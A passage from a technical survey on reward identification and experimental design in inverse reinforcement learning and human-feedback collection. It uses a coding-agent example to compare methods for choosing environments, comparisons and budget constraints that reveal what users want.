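- $x_1-0.9x_2-y_1+0.5y_2=0.18$, for switching from state 1;
- $x_2-0.9x_1-y_2+0.5y_1=-0.22$, for switching from state 2.

Each right side is the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old share, which was one half. Using the first two equations to eliminate $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the third leaves $0.8(x_1-x_2)=0.8$, so state 1 is worth 1 more than state 2, which is the uneven reward up to a constant. The fourth equation gives the same answer, since $M$ has rank 3. If people had kept choosing evenly, every right side would be zero and every solution would have $x_1=x_2$, which is the flat reward.

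### Changing when a session ends

A deployer can change how likely a session is to continue, even though it can't change how patient people are. If a session continues after each step with probability $q$, and people get nothing after it ends, a reward one step ahead counts for $\beta q$ instead of $\beta$. With $\beta=0.9$ and $q=5/9$, the effective discount factor is 0.5. People need to know $q$, and changing it must not affect what they get from the current step (an exclusion restriction).

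The method also depends on what people expect to happen after the session ends. A fixed payoff doesn't affect the method, because it adds the same amount to every action, but a payoff that depends on where the session stops can mislead the deployer. Suppose a developer who is cut off halfway through a repair opens a new session and continues from the same code. The half-finished repair then keeps its full value, and the effective discount factor is still 0.9. People with the uneven reward would still choose evenly, and a deployer who assumed a factor of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that they were indifferent.

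Researchers handle the end of a session in different ways. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat a halted run as if it stayed in its last state from then on. Cao and colleagues show that a fixed deadline can identify the reward within a single environment if the final payoff is known and the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches.

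The deadline helps because the last decision affects nothing later except the known payoff. Choices there reveal the differences in reward between the actions in each state, and earlier choices reveal how the states compare. If actions have deterministic outcomes and people can stay where they start, Cao and colleagues prove that the session needs only one more decision than it takes to reach the farthest state, which means two decisions in the two-state example. Starting in state 1 with a final payoff of zero, people with the uneven reward split evenly at the first decision. Those still in state 1 at the second decision leave it 71% of the time, whereas people with the flat reward split evenly at both decisions.

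### Changes that satisfy the condition but reveal little

The rank condition assumes that the deployer knows the choice probabilities exactly. With a finite log, two changes that both satisfy the condition can differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table compares three second environments for the two-state example. In all three cases, the first environment has a discount factor of 0.9 and a switch that always works. The last column gives roughly how many choices in state 1 are needed to put the uneven reward's prediction two standard errors from an even split.

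| Second environment | Share leaving state 1, flat reward | Share leaving state 1, uneven reward | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 100 |
| Switching works half the time | 50% | 52% | 2,400 |
| Discount factor of 0.89 | 50% | 50.25% | 160,000 |

Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the system of equations, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward has no effect. The second smallest measures the weakest response among the other directions. If it is tiny compared with the largest, small errors in the observed choices become large errors in the reward.

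The deployer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and even a slight error can make a matrix whose rank is too low appear to have the required rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the truth in spectral norm (the most that the error can stretch a vector of length 1), the real environments satisfy the condition whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated $M$ exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}$ times the larger discount factor. In the two-state example, this allows an $\epsilon$ of about 0.18 when the second discount factor is 0.5, but only 0.004 when it is 0.89.

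### What no set of environments can reveal

Rolland and colleagues call a state variable, such as the weather, exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value and not on what people do. They prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of environments can identify an unrestricted reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

For the coding agent, suppose that some weeks bring many bug reports and others few, regardless of what developers do. Adding a bonus $c$ to every reward in busy weeks raises the long-run value of each kind of week by the matching entry of $(I-\beta W)^{-1}(c,0)$, where $W$ holds the probabilities of moving between busy and quiet weeks. That entry is the expected discounted total of the bonuses from that week on. Every action available in a given week gains the same amount, so developers behave as before. The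 same is true in environments with a different $W$ or $\beta$, so the deployer can never learn from developers' choices whether they like busy weeks.

This ambiguity is harmless while nobody can influence the variable, because a mistaken bonus for busy weeks can't lead to a bad decision. It matters if a later version of the agent can decide when to release software, and so how many bug reports arrive. The old logs would fit equally well with a reward that makes the agent seek busy weeks and one that makes it avoid them.

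### Restricting the reward to known features

One way around this result is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the example of the three properties of a patch. With $d$ features, the unknowns are the $2|S|$ state values and the $d$ weights. Rolland and colleagues add $d$ columns for the weights to the matrix, and a block of rows requiring the reward to equal the weighted sum. If the features are linearly independent and no weighted sum of them is constant, a rank of $2|S|+d$ identifies the reward exactly. If some weighted sum is constant, the required rank is one lower and identifies the reward up to a constant.

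They tested this on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. Its state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes independently of the firm's decisions. The two environments differed only in how volatile productivity was. Without restrictions, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed for 400 states. The independence of productivity explains only a small part of this gap, since it leaves just one free number for each of the 20 productivity levels. Most of the rest is presumably because the two environments differed so little.

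Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward depended only on sales, capital after depreciation and investment. The rank of the enlarged matrix was 803, exactly $2\times400+3$, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The assumption ruled out a bonus for high productivity in itself, which the data could never have done. But if the assumed features leave out something that affects choices, the estimated weights on the others can be wrong.

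One environment can be enough if we assume that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which softmax choices in that environment then identify the reward up to a constant. The condition is that only a constant potential produces a shaping term that depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues point out that identification from two discount factors requires the same condition. The two-state example satisfies it. The uneven reward differs between staying and switching, so the assumption rules it out, and an even split means that people are indifferent. However, the assumption doesn't hold for anyone who cares how a result comes about.

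### Rewards with a simple structure

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study a harder case, in which the reward can change during a task. They assume the reward has a simple structure but don't specify that structure in advance. They prove that their first method always finds the reward that changes the fewest times. The method works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period of constant reward until no single reward fits the choices in it.

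In tests, a simulated agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid for 50 steps while its reward changed five times. Given the agent's exact policy, the method found every change. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded runs, it needed 8 million runs to find all five changes in every trial. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000.

Their second method assumes that the reward at each step combines a few features, which don't have to be known in advance. It puts the rewards for all the steps into one table and looks for the lowest-rank table that fits the behaviour, using an approximation that can be computed efficiently. The rewards it learned on an open grid predicted behaviour almost as well as the true reward did, both on a grid with barriers and on one with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. Two earlier methods did worse on both grids.

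The simulated rewards had the structure that each method assumes, so these results show how well the methods work when their assumptions are true. If what people want drifts gradually, the explanation with the fewest changes will be wrong however much data the deployer collects.

### Settling for one new environment

A deployer may only need to know how the agent should act in one new environment, such as the next release, just as an economist may only need to answer one counterfactual question. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, where a very high tax on new cars had hardly varied. Gillingham's team estimated what car buyers wanted under that tax, then used the estimates to predict the effects of other tax rates.

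Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition under which every reward that fits two observed environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a third. Adding the third environment to the system must increase the rank by exactly $|S|$. That increase is just enough to determine the new environment's $|S|$ unknown state values, so it doesn't narrow down the reward. If the rank increases by more, people's choices in the third environment would reveal something new about the reward, and some reward that fits the first two environments would lead to suboptimal behaviour in the third.

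The investment model meets this condition even without known features. The two observed environments had volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and the rewards that fitted both also gave the right policy at a volatility of 0.6. Rolland and colleagues also tested a grid where wind from one of four directions pushes the agent an extra square. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is never fully identified, but after observing four environments with different wind patterns, they could find the best policy for any other pattern. Observing more environments didn't help. They conjecture that the number needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

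Observing behaviour at two discount factors can also be enough to predict it at any third. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an action whose transition matrix commutes with all the others, which means that taking it before or after another action doesn't change where people are likely to end up. Staying put is such an action in the two-state example. The prediction also worked on the windy grid, where moves near the edge don't commute, so the condition isn't strictly necessary. But the prediction can fail without it, as Rolland and colleagues show with an example that has three states and two actions.

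### Why some layouts reveal more than others

Larian and colleagues consider the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features and people choose perfectly. They prove that feedback from an environment reveals the weights only along the feature differences between its possible trajectories. If a second environment produces a difference that the first can't, some wrong weights will fit unlimited feedback from the first but fail in the second. This extends the earlier argument about pairs of patches to whole sequences of actions.

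Learning from one task can help in another without the reverse being true. In one pair of grids with white and grey squares, every reward that fitted the best behaviour in the first grid also fitted the best behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fitted the second did not fit the first. Someone who learned from the first grid could therefore act well in both, while someone who learned from the second might fail in the first. Larian and colleagues then sampled 200 layouts of six squares each. Some layouts narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey squares, left a wide range. The amount of feedback did not explain this difference, since they used every optimal demonstration that each layout allowed.

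A few well-chosen layouts can replace many. In two larger tests, each with 50 layouts, Larian and colleagues held out ten and selected from the rest. Depending on the test and the type of feedback, an average of 4.3 to 12 layouts supplied every constraint on the weights that the full training set could provide. The rewards learned from them led to little or no loss on the held-out layouts. Their selection method assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward, but a deployer has to choose layouts without knowing it.

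## How should the next task be chosen?

A deployer who doesn't know the reward can work out which rewards fit people's behaviour so far, then choose a next task where those rewards would lead to different behaviour. The number of tasks this takes depends on how much of each task the deployer controls. This is easiest when the deployer can build any environment.

### Finding a reward by binary search

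Amin and Singh describe a two-stage procedure for such an experimenter, assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that people always choose the better option. The first stage finds the states people like most and least. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets people in each state either stay or move to its partner. Anyone who stays likes that state at least as much as its partner. A single experiment can test every pair, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, seven rounds find the best one and seven more find the worst.

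The second stage measures the rewards of the other states on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. In each state, people can stay permanently or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble gives an average reward of $p$ per step, so the choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below $p$.

Suppose a coding agent has put a workaround in place for a bug, and a developer can keep it or let the agent attempt a full repair. Success leads to the best state, while failure breaks the program for good, which is the worst. If the workaround is really worth 0.3, the first three rounds go like this:

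| Round | Chance that the repair succeeds | Developer's choice | Remaining range for the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Attempt the repair | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | Keep the workaround | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 37.5% | Attempt the repair | 0.25 to 0.375 |

After six rounds, the midpoint of the range is within 0.01 of the true value. The experimenter can set a different $p$ in every state, so the searches for all the remaining states run at the same time, and the whole procedure takes 20 experiments for 100 states. In general, it takes $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ experiments for $d$ states and accuracy $\epsilon$. Doubling the number of states adds two rounds.

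However, the search cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the developer chooses by softmax with a noise of 0.1 on this scale, the chance of an error is 12% in the first round, 38% in the second and 32% in the third, so 37% of such searches would end in the right range. Later rounds tend to be harder because they offer gambles close in value to the state. The experimenter could repeat each question, or keep a probability for every candidate reward, so that a surprising answer makes a candidate less likely without ruling it out.

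### Adjusting a known reward

Amin and colleagues get a similar result from a single fixed environment. In each state, a person can stay or move to a reference state, where they remain and receive zero reward. The experimenter adds a known task reward to each state and changes it between rounds. In the workaround example, the reference state is the broken program, and the task reward is a penalty for keeping the workaround. If the developer keeps the workaround with no penalty, gives it up at a penalty of 0.5 and keeps it at 0.25, the workaround's reward lies between 0.25 and 0.5. This version doesn't need to find the best and worst states first, so it takes $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations however many states there are.

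This is consistent with the earlier result that a known bonus reveals nothing new about people who choose by softmax. The changing fee helps here because perfect choosers don't otherwise show how much better one action is than another. Amin and colleagues also assume that reward depends only on the state. Otherwise, the developer might dislike the act of giving up the workaround, and no fee could distinguish that from liking the workaround itself.

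Both procedures need an experimenter who can choose each task freely. If the experimenter can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues can limit the number of mistakes an agent makes, but they can't generally guarantee that it identifies the reward.

### Choosing from a limited menu

A deployer can usually try only some of the possible tasks. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. At each step, the deployer considers every response that people might give in each environment under the rewards that still fit their earlier responses. The deployer then picks the environment whose least informative response would rule out the largest volume of rewards.

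A greedy rule can't do much worse here than a rule that plans ahead. A reward can be ruled out only once, so a result rules out at most as much late in the series as it would have early on. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. Suppose the best plan of $n$ experiments is sure to rule out a volume $G$, and the greedy rule has so far ruled out $F$. Then some environment on the menu is sure to close at least $1/n$ of the gap $G-F$. Otherwise, every environment could return a result that closed less than that, and by diminishing returns $n$ such results would fall short of $G$, contradicting the plan's guarantee.

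The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $1-1/n$ each time, and after $B$ experiments it is at most

$$G\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^B \le G\,e^{-B/n}.$$

If the best plan uses five experiments, the greedy rule needs at most $5\ln 100$, or about 23, to rule out 99% of the volume of rewards that the best plan rules out. The guarantee covers only volume, and a small set of remaining rewards can still include some that lead to very different behaviour.

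Amin and Singh tested the rule on the 10-by-10 mazes described earlier, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. Exact volumes were too hard to compute, so in each round they compared ten candidate mazes using 1,000 sampled rewards. After 25 rounds, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged 0.27. The better of two rules that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97, and no single maze had brought the error below 5. The smaller rewards were only 1, so an estimate with an error of 0.97 could miss one of them entirely.

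The greedy rule did as well in 16 rounds as random choice did in 25. It drew its candidates from the same distribution as one of the random rules, so its advantage came from choosing among them. The random rules also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical mazes provided no further information. Random assignment can protect against confounding, but it is a slow way to find informative tasks.

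Larian and colleagues also rely on diminishing returns, first to choose layouts and then to choose questions within them. Spreading the same number of questions evenly over the layouts gave worse results on unseen grids. When they compared types of feedback using five questions in one grid, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most, because each one shows that an action beats every alternative at each state along the way. With unlimited questions, comparisons narrowed them down most, because they can also rank two poor trajectories.

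### Asking only about what affects decisions

Volume gives equal importance to every part of the reward, including states that nobody sensible would visit. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose environments by how much reward the agent stands to lose. For an environment $m$ and a reward $r$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is the gap between the best achievable value, $V^*_r(m)$, and the value of $\pi$. Averaging this gap over the deployer's beliefs about $r$ gives the Bayesian regret. The rule finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret in each environment, then picks the environment where even that policy has the most to lose:

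$$\max_m\ \min_\pi\ E_r\big[V^*_r(m)-V^\pi_r(m)\big].$$

In the coding agent example, the deployer might think it equally likely that users care only about passing tests or only about repairing the bug, with a weight of 2 in either case. On an ordinary task, the same patch is best in both cases, so the regret is zero. On the task with weak tests, the agent must choose between a patch that passes the tests and one that repairs the bug. Either choice loses 2 if users wanted the other, which happens half the time, so the Bayesian regret is 1. The rule therefore picks the task with weak tests.

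Suppose the deployer also doesn't know whether the penalty for a patch that deletes the user's files should be 5 or 50. If every task on the menu offers a better option, the agent should avoid that patch either way. The uncertainty then adds nothing to the regret, so the rule doesn't choose experiments to resolve it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the regret is zero across the menu, optimising the average of the plausible rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every environment on it. But the proof doesn't cover environments outside the menu, where the exact penalty for deleting files might matter.

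One illustration of the rule uses a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. An expert walks to the nearest goal, so watching it in one fixed maze reveals only that goal. After seeing two walks in each of three mazes chosen by the rule, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. It did not find all the goals when the mazes were random, with a 30% chance of an obstacle in each square. Some random mazes blocked every route to a goal, so the expert's behaviour revealed nothing. The regret rule tends to avoid such mazes, because regret is small where even the best policy achieves almost nothing.

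The results were less clear in continuous control, where the expert steers a point through a maze or moves a simulated robot. Each method used 50 expert runs. The learner could spread them over five of 20 environments (ten in the maze) or use a single environment for all of them. The table shows average scores and standard errors on ten other environments. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches the expert.

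| How the learner used the 50 runs | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| One environment, copying the expert's actions | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, choosing environments by regret did no better than choosing them at random, though both did better than using a single environment. Varying the environment seems to have mattered more in those two cases than selecting it carefully. The regret rule did better on Swimmer and the maze, but the standard errors are large. On Swimmer, plain imitation beat every method that inferred a reward, and the copied actions worked well even though the new environments changed gravity and the robot's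 body. If good behaviour hardly depends on the environment, a deployer may not need to infer the reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also had to simplify the rule for these tests. They had no full set of beliefs about the reward, so they used one estimate from each environment seen so far and treated these estimates as equally likely. Five rough estimates may be a poor guide to what the learner doesn't know. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

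### When someone has already written down a reward

Many designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and revise the function when something goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, valid mainly in the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer with intended reward $r^*$ writes down $\tilde r$ with probability

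$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{V(\tilde r;\,r^*)/\sigma}.$$

Here $V(\tilde r; r^*)$ is how well an agent that follows $\tilde r$ in the training environment performs as measured by $r^*$. This is the softmax formula again, applied to a choice among reward functions.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, but a reward with one would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the two are equally plausible. In their simulations, the robot plans for the worst plausible reward and so avoids the lava. It would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. The researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

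*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for choosing those questions. In its example, a designer adjusts a flight-shopping assistant's reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop one, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The method then has the designer compare two rewards that ignore stops. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. The designer prefers the second, which shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth the extra $2. The designer would never have revealed this preference by watching the assistant choose correctly, because neither flight is the best available.

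The method picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - E_r\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the answer is, in bits. The second term subtracts the noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain even if the deployer knew the reward. The table applies the formula to the coding agent, assuming the three sets of weights from the first section are equally likely.

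| Comparison shown to users | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the weights were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working patch or broken patch | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two identical patches | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tests pass but bug remains, or bug fixed but tests fail | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The second row shows why a deployer shouldn't simply ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Users would pick between identical patches at random, so their answers would be hard to predict but wouldn't help identify what they wanted.

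Mindermann and colleagues found that questions chosen by information gain clearly beat random ones in tests with 20 questions and simulated answers. The advantage grew over time, as random questions rarely concern the few things still in doubt. Even random questions about small sets of rewards did better after five rounds than asking for the best reward overall, because they made the designer compare imperfect options.

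*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses information gain to choose the environment. The system proposes a driving scene, the designer revises the reward so that a simulated car behaves well there, and the system updates its estimate of the intended reward. In tests with simulated designers, choosing scenes this way led to better driving in new scenes than choosing them at random or choosing those with the most cars and obstacles close by. The proposed scenes also tended to make the current reward fail, although the method doesn't search for failures. In one, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

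Choosing scenes by information gain tends to find failures because a scene can distinguish between plausible rewards only if they call for different driving, and the current reward is then likely to get some of that driving wrong. A search for failures alone would have to define failure in advance, for example as a collision, and would miss a scene where the car narrowly avoids one. But information gain can find only the disagreements between rewards that appear in scenes the simulator can produce. He and Dragan note that their method works best when the available scenes include everything the car will later meet.

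### When the agent's own policy is the experiment

People adapt to what an agent does, so the agent's policy is part of their environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds by softmax. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so it can choose a better policy.

Suppose a coding agent runs a slow security scan on half its patches. Users know the rate but can't tell which patches were scanned, and they decide whether to review each patch or merge it without review. Reviewing is worth $x$ more than merging if the patch was scanned and $y$ more if it wasn't. The log-odds of reviewing are then $(x+y)/2$, so 73% of users review whether $(x,y)$ is $(0,2)$ or $(1,1)$. If the agent scans every patch, the share falls to 50% in the first case and stays at 73% in the second.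 A fixed policy of scanning half the patches can't distinguish the two cases because both predict the same choices, which is also why ordinary tasks couldn't distinguish passing tests from repairing bugs.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed policy gives the leader enough information to act well, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore changes the policy as it learns. It selects policies by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the response probabilities depend on each combination of unknown weights. It favours policies that are informative about combinations with little evidence so far.

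They prove that the leader's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ observations, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. Four times as many observations therefore roughly halve the loss. The proof requires an initial phase of exploration, which can be very long if the follower's choices are nearly free of noise. In a simulated contest between rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including choosing a new random policy each round.

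### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they collect human feedback. In the standard method, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the selection of comparisons as a sequential experiment with a limited budget. The original version of the method already included a simple form of this selection. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), people compared the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most.

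Recent methods differ in which pairs they prefer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, where the two rewards are almost equal. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) instead recommends moderate differences in reward, along with pairs that cover a wide range of outputs. Fisher information shows how both can be right. If the features of two outputs differ by a vector $\delta$ and a share $p$ of people prefer the first, one answer contributes

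$$p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

For a given $\delta$, this is largest at a tie, when $p$ is one half. A larger $\delta$ also adds information, but it usually makes the answer more predictable, which moves $p$ away from one half. When only one weight is unknown and the developer can make the difference any size, the best compromise is a pair where about 92% of people would choose the better output. Near-ties are therefore most useful when the two outputs are good in different ways.

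*Reviving The Classics* applies this calculation to the last layer of a neural reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. It also finds that comparing answers to different prompts makes much better use of each label. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects the prompts and pairs of answers for which the difference in reward is most uncertain. This favours the ones least like those people have already judged. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several selection rules across prompts and training methods, and its two new rules produce strong results from fewer labels.

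The benefit of careful selection depends on how many labels are available. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a rule based on information gain produced better data when labels were scarce. When labels were almost unlimited, a method that ranks outputs by how often they win gave more stable results than choosing pairs at random.

A selection rule can only choose from the comparisons available. If every pair comes from an ordinary task, the information gain about whether people want passing tests or repaired bugs is zero for all of them, and the developer has to add a task with weak tests before any rule can select it. Disagreement between reward models may not reveal that such a task is missing, since models trained on similar data can be wrong in the same way.

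### Trying the designs on people

Most tests of environment design used a program in place of a person. Amin and Singh, and Kleine Buening and colleagues, gave their simulated experts a reward to optimise. Mindermann and colleagues generated the designer's answers from the same formula their method uses to interpret them. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

These tests show how quickly a design works when its model of people is correct. They don't show whether people can find the best route through an unfamiliar maze or judge a 37.5% chance accurately. The simulated experts have the same reward in every environment, so the tests can't show whether people want the same things in unusual situations as in ordinary ones. Mistakes by real people could do more damage in these designs than in a random sample of tasks, because the selection rules favour unusual tasks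 and close decisions.

He and Dragan tested their method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for the simulated car. Each design went through four rounds, with scenes chosen by information gain, by difficulty or at random. Nobody knew the true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and driving off the road. Designs made with scenes chosen by information gain led to the fewest violations in new scenes. The experts also rated some scenes highly as edge cases when the car had a near miss but broke none of the criteria.

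That is encouraging, but there were few participants, and they knew how to turn a preference into a reward function. Users of a coding agent would express their preferences by choosing patches, and they might not notice the flaw that makes a task informative.

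## What does varying the constraints reveal?

A developer who always asks the coding agent for both a thorough repair and a full test run hasn't shown which matters more. If the deployer limits computing time so that only one is possible, the developer has to choose between them. Limits are informative because rewards that explain the same behaviour can recommend different policies once a cost limit applies, as Lazzati and Metelli point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025).

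### Two budgets for the same repair

Economists call this approach revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could afford another shows that they like the first at least as much.

Suppose a developer has an hour before a release. After fixing the reported bug, the agent can repair related cases, such as other inputs that cause the same crash, in six minutes each. If the developer asks for $x$ cases, $y$ minutes remain, where $6x + y = 60$. On another day each case takes three minutes, but the agent starts 18 minutes late, so $3x + y = 42$. The two budget lines cross at six cases and 24 minutes.

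If the developer asks for four cases when each takes six minutes, the fourth was worth at least six minutes to them and the fifth at most six. If they ask for eight when each takes three minutes, the eighth was worth at least three minutes and the ninth at most three. If a minute is always worth the same and each further case is worth no more than the one before, the fifth to eighth cases are worth between three and six minutes each. Trying more times per case would narrow that range. If the developer makes no mistakes, these choices also rule out a reward with the same fixed weight on every case. With that reward, they would ask for as many cases as possible when a case was worth more than the time it took, and for none when it was worth less.

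Choices can also refute the whole model. Suppose that on the first day the developer asks for eight cases at six minutes each, which leaves 12 minutes, and on the second day asks for four cases at three minutes each, which leaves 30. On the first day they could have chosen four cases with 36 minutes left, which is six minutes more than their second-day choice left for the same number of cases. On the second day they could have chosen eight cases with 18 minutes left, which is six minutes more than their first-day choice left. No fixed reward that increases with both repairs and spare time can explain both choices. Such a contradiction can appear only if the budget lines cross. If one budget allowed everything the other did and more, no two choices that used all the available time could conflict.

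Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, conversely, any finite set of budget choices without such contradictions fits some reward that increases in every good and has diminishing returns. Budget choices alone therefore can't refute diminishing returns, which the bounds above assume. Hal Varian turned the result into a practical test in 1982 and showed how to bound people's preferences between options they had never faced together.

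A single contradiction may be just a mistake, so economists also measure its size. On the first day, the developer's later choice would have saved six of the 60 minutes. If we assume people overlook savings of up to a tenth, the two choices no longer contradict each other.

### Limits that affect only the future

Most of the identification results so far assumed that the discount factor is known, but ordinary logs don't show it. For example, a developer who skips the full test suite may dislike waiting, or may care little about bugs that appear next month.

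Suppose the deployer gives each developer a monthly allowance of test runs. A run is as useful today to a developer with two runs left as to one with twenty, but the one with two has more reason to save it. If developers with few runs left use them more sparingly, they must care about the future. This argument relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the remaining allowance affects choices only by changing future options, not present reward.

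*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of further costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until their spending reached $5,726. A patient just below $2,510 paid the same share for today's prescription as one far below it, but only patients who looked ahead would cut back before they reached the threshold.

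The argument becomes an equation if we know the reward of one reference action. Let that action be skipping the suite, with a reward of zero in every state, and set the noise $\sigma$ to 1. The softmax formula then gives

$$V(s) = m(s) + \beta\,E[V(s') \mid s, \text{skip}], \qquad m(s) = -\log \pi(\text{skip}\mid s).$$

The log supplies $m$ and the transition probabilities, so $\beta$ determines every state value. Let $F_\beta(s)$ be the average value of the next state after running the suite, minus its average value after skipping. The log-odds of running the suite, $L(s)$, equal its present reward plus $\beta F_\beta(s)$. For two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ where running it has the same present reward, subtraction gives

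$$L(s_1) - L(s_2) = \beta\,[F_\beta(s_1) - F_\beta(s_2)].$$

This is Abbring and Daljord's moment condition. The left side is the observed change in behaviour, and the only unknown on the right side is $\beta$.

More than one value of $\beta$ can satisfy the condition because $\beta$ also affects the values of future states. The same choices could come from people giving a little weight to a large difference between two futures or a lot of weight to a small one. In one example with three states, the log-odds differ by 0.04, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, each with its own reward function. Abbring and Daljord prove that only finitely many discount factors fit once we exclude values close to 1, provided that people respond to the change or the change satisfies a rank condition. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord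 and Iskhakov, 2020) tightens the limit to at most one discount factor per state.

The answer is unique if the reference action resets the situation. Abbring and Daljord use John Rust's study of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Replacement always returns the mileage to zero, so the value of everything that follows doesn't depend on the earlier mileage. That value cancels out of $F_\beta$, and the equation becomes linear in $\beta$. For a coding agent, restoring a clean copy of the program could be such a reset. The bus example still requires two mileages at which running the bus costs the same, an assumption Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.

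A second exclusion restriction can also help. In another of their examples, one condition allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. With a finite sample, however, no value satisfies both conditions exactly. The estimated set contains everything from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91, so the deployer still couldn't tell whether people were patient.

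Magnac and Thesmar had earlier found a restriction that makes the equation linear in every case. It requires the difference between the two plans described earlier to be the same in both states. Here, that difference is the gain from running the suite now and skipping it next time, instead of skipping it both times. In the three-state example above, this restriction gives a single discount factor of 0.31. The plans extend into the future, however, so a change in the allowance will usually change the difference between them. A deployer can argue that a test run is equally useful today whatever remains of the allowance, but it is much harder to argue that two artificial plans always differ by the same amount. Abbring and Daljord note that applied studies often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as if it covered the simpler restriction.

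### A chance of losing an option next time

*Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schneider, 2020) gets a single answer by varying the probability that people will lose some of their options. Suppose developers can use either a large model or a small one in each session. A notice warns them that using the large model now may make it unavailable in the next session. The risk is 10% under notice A and 50% under notice B, and there is no such risk if they use the small model.

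Let $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ be these chances, $L_A$ and $L_B$ the log-odds of using the large model, and $\Lambda$ the average loss from being restricted next time. Schneider's formula then becomes

$$\beta = \frac{L_A - L_B}{(\rho_B - \rho_A)\,\Lambda}.$$

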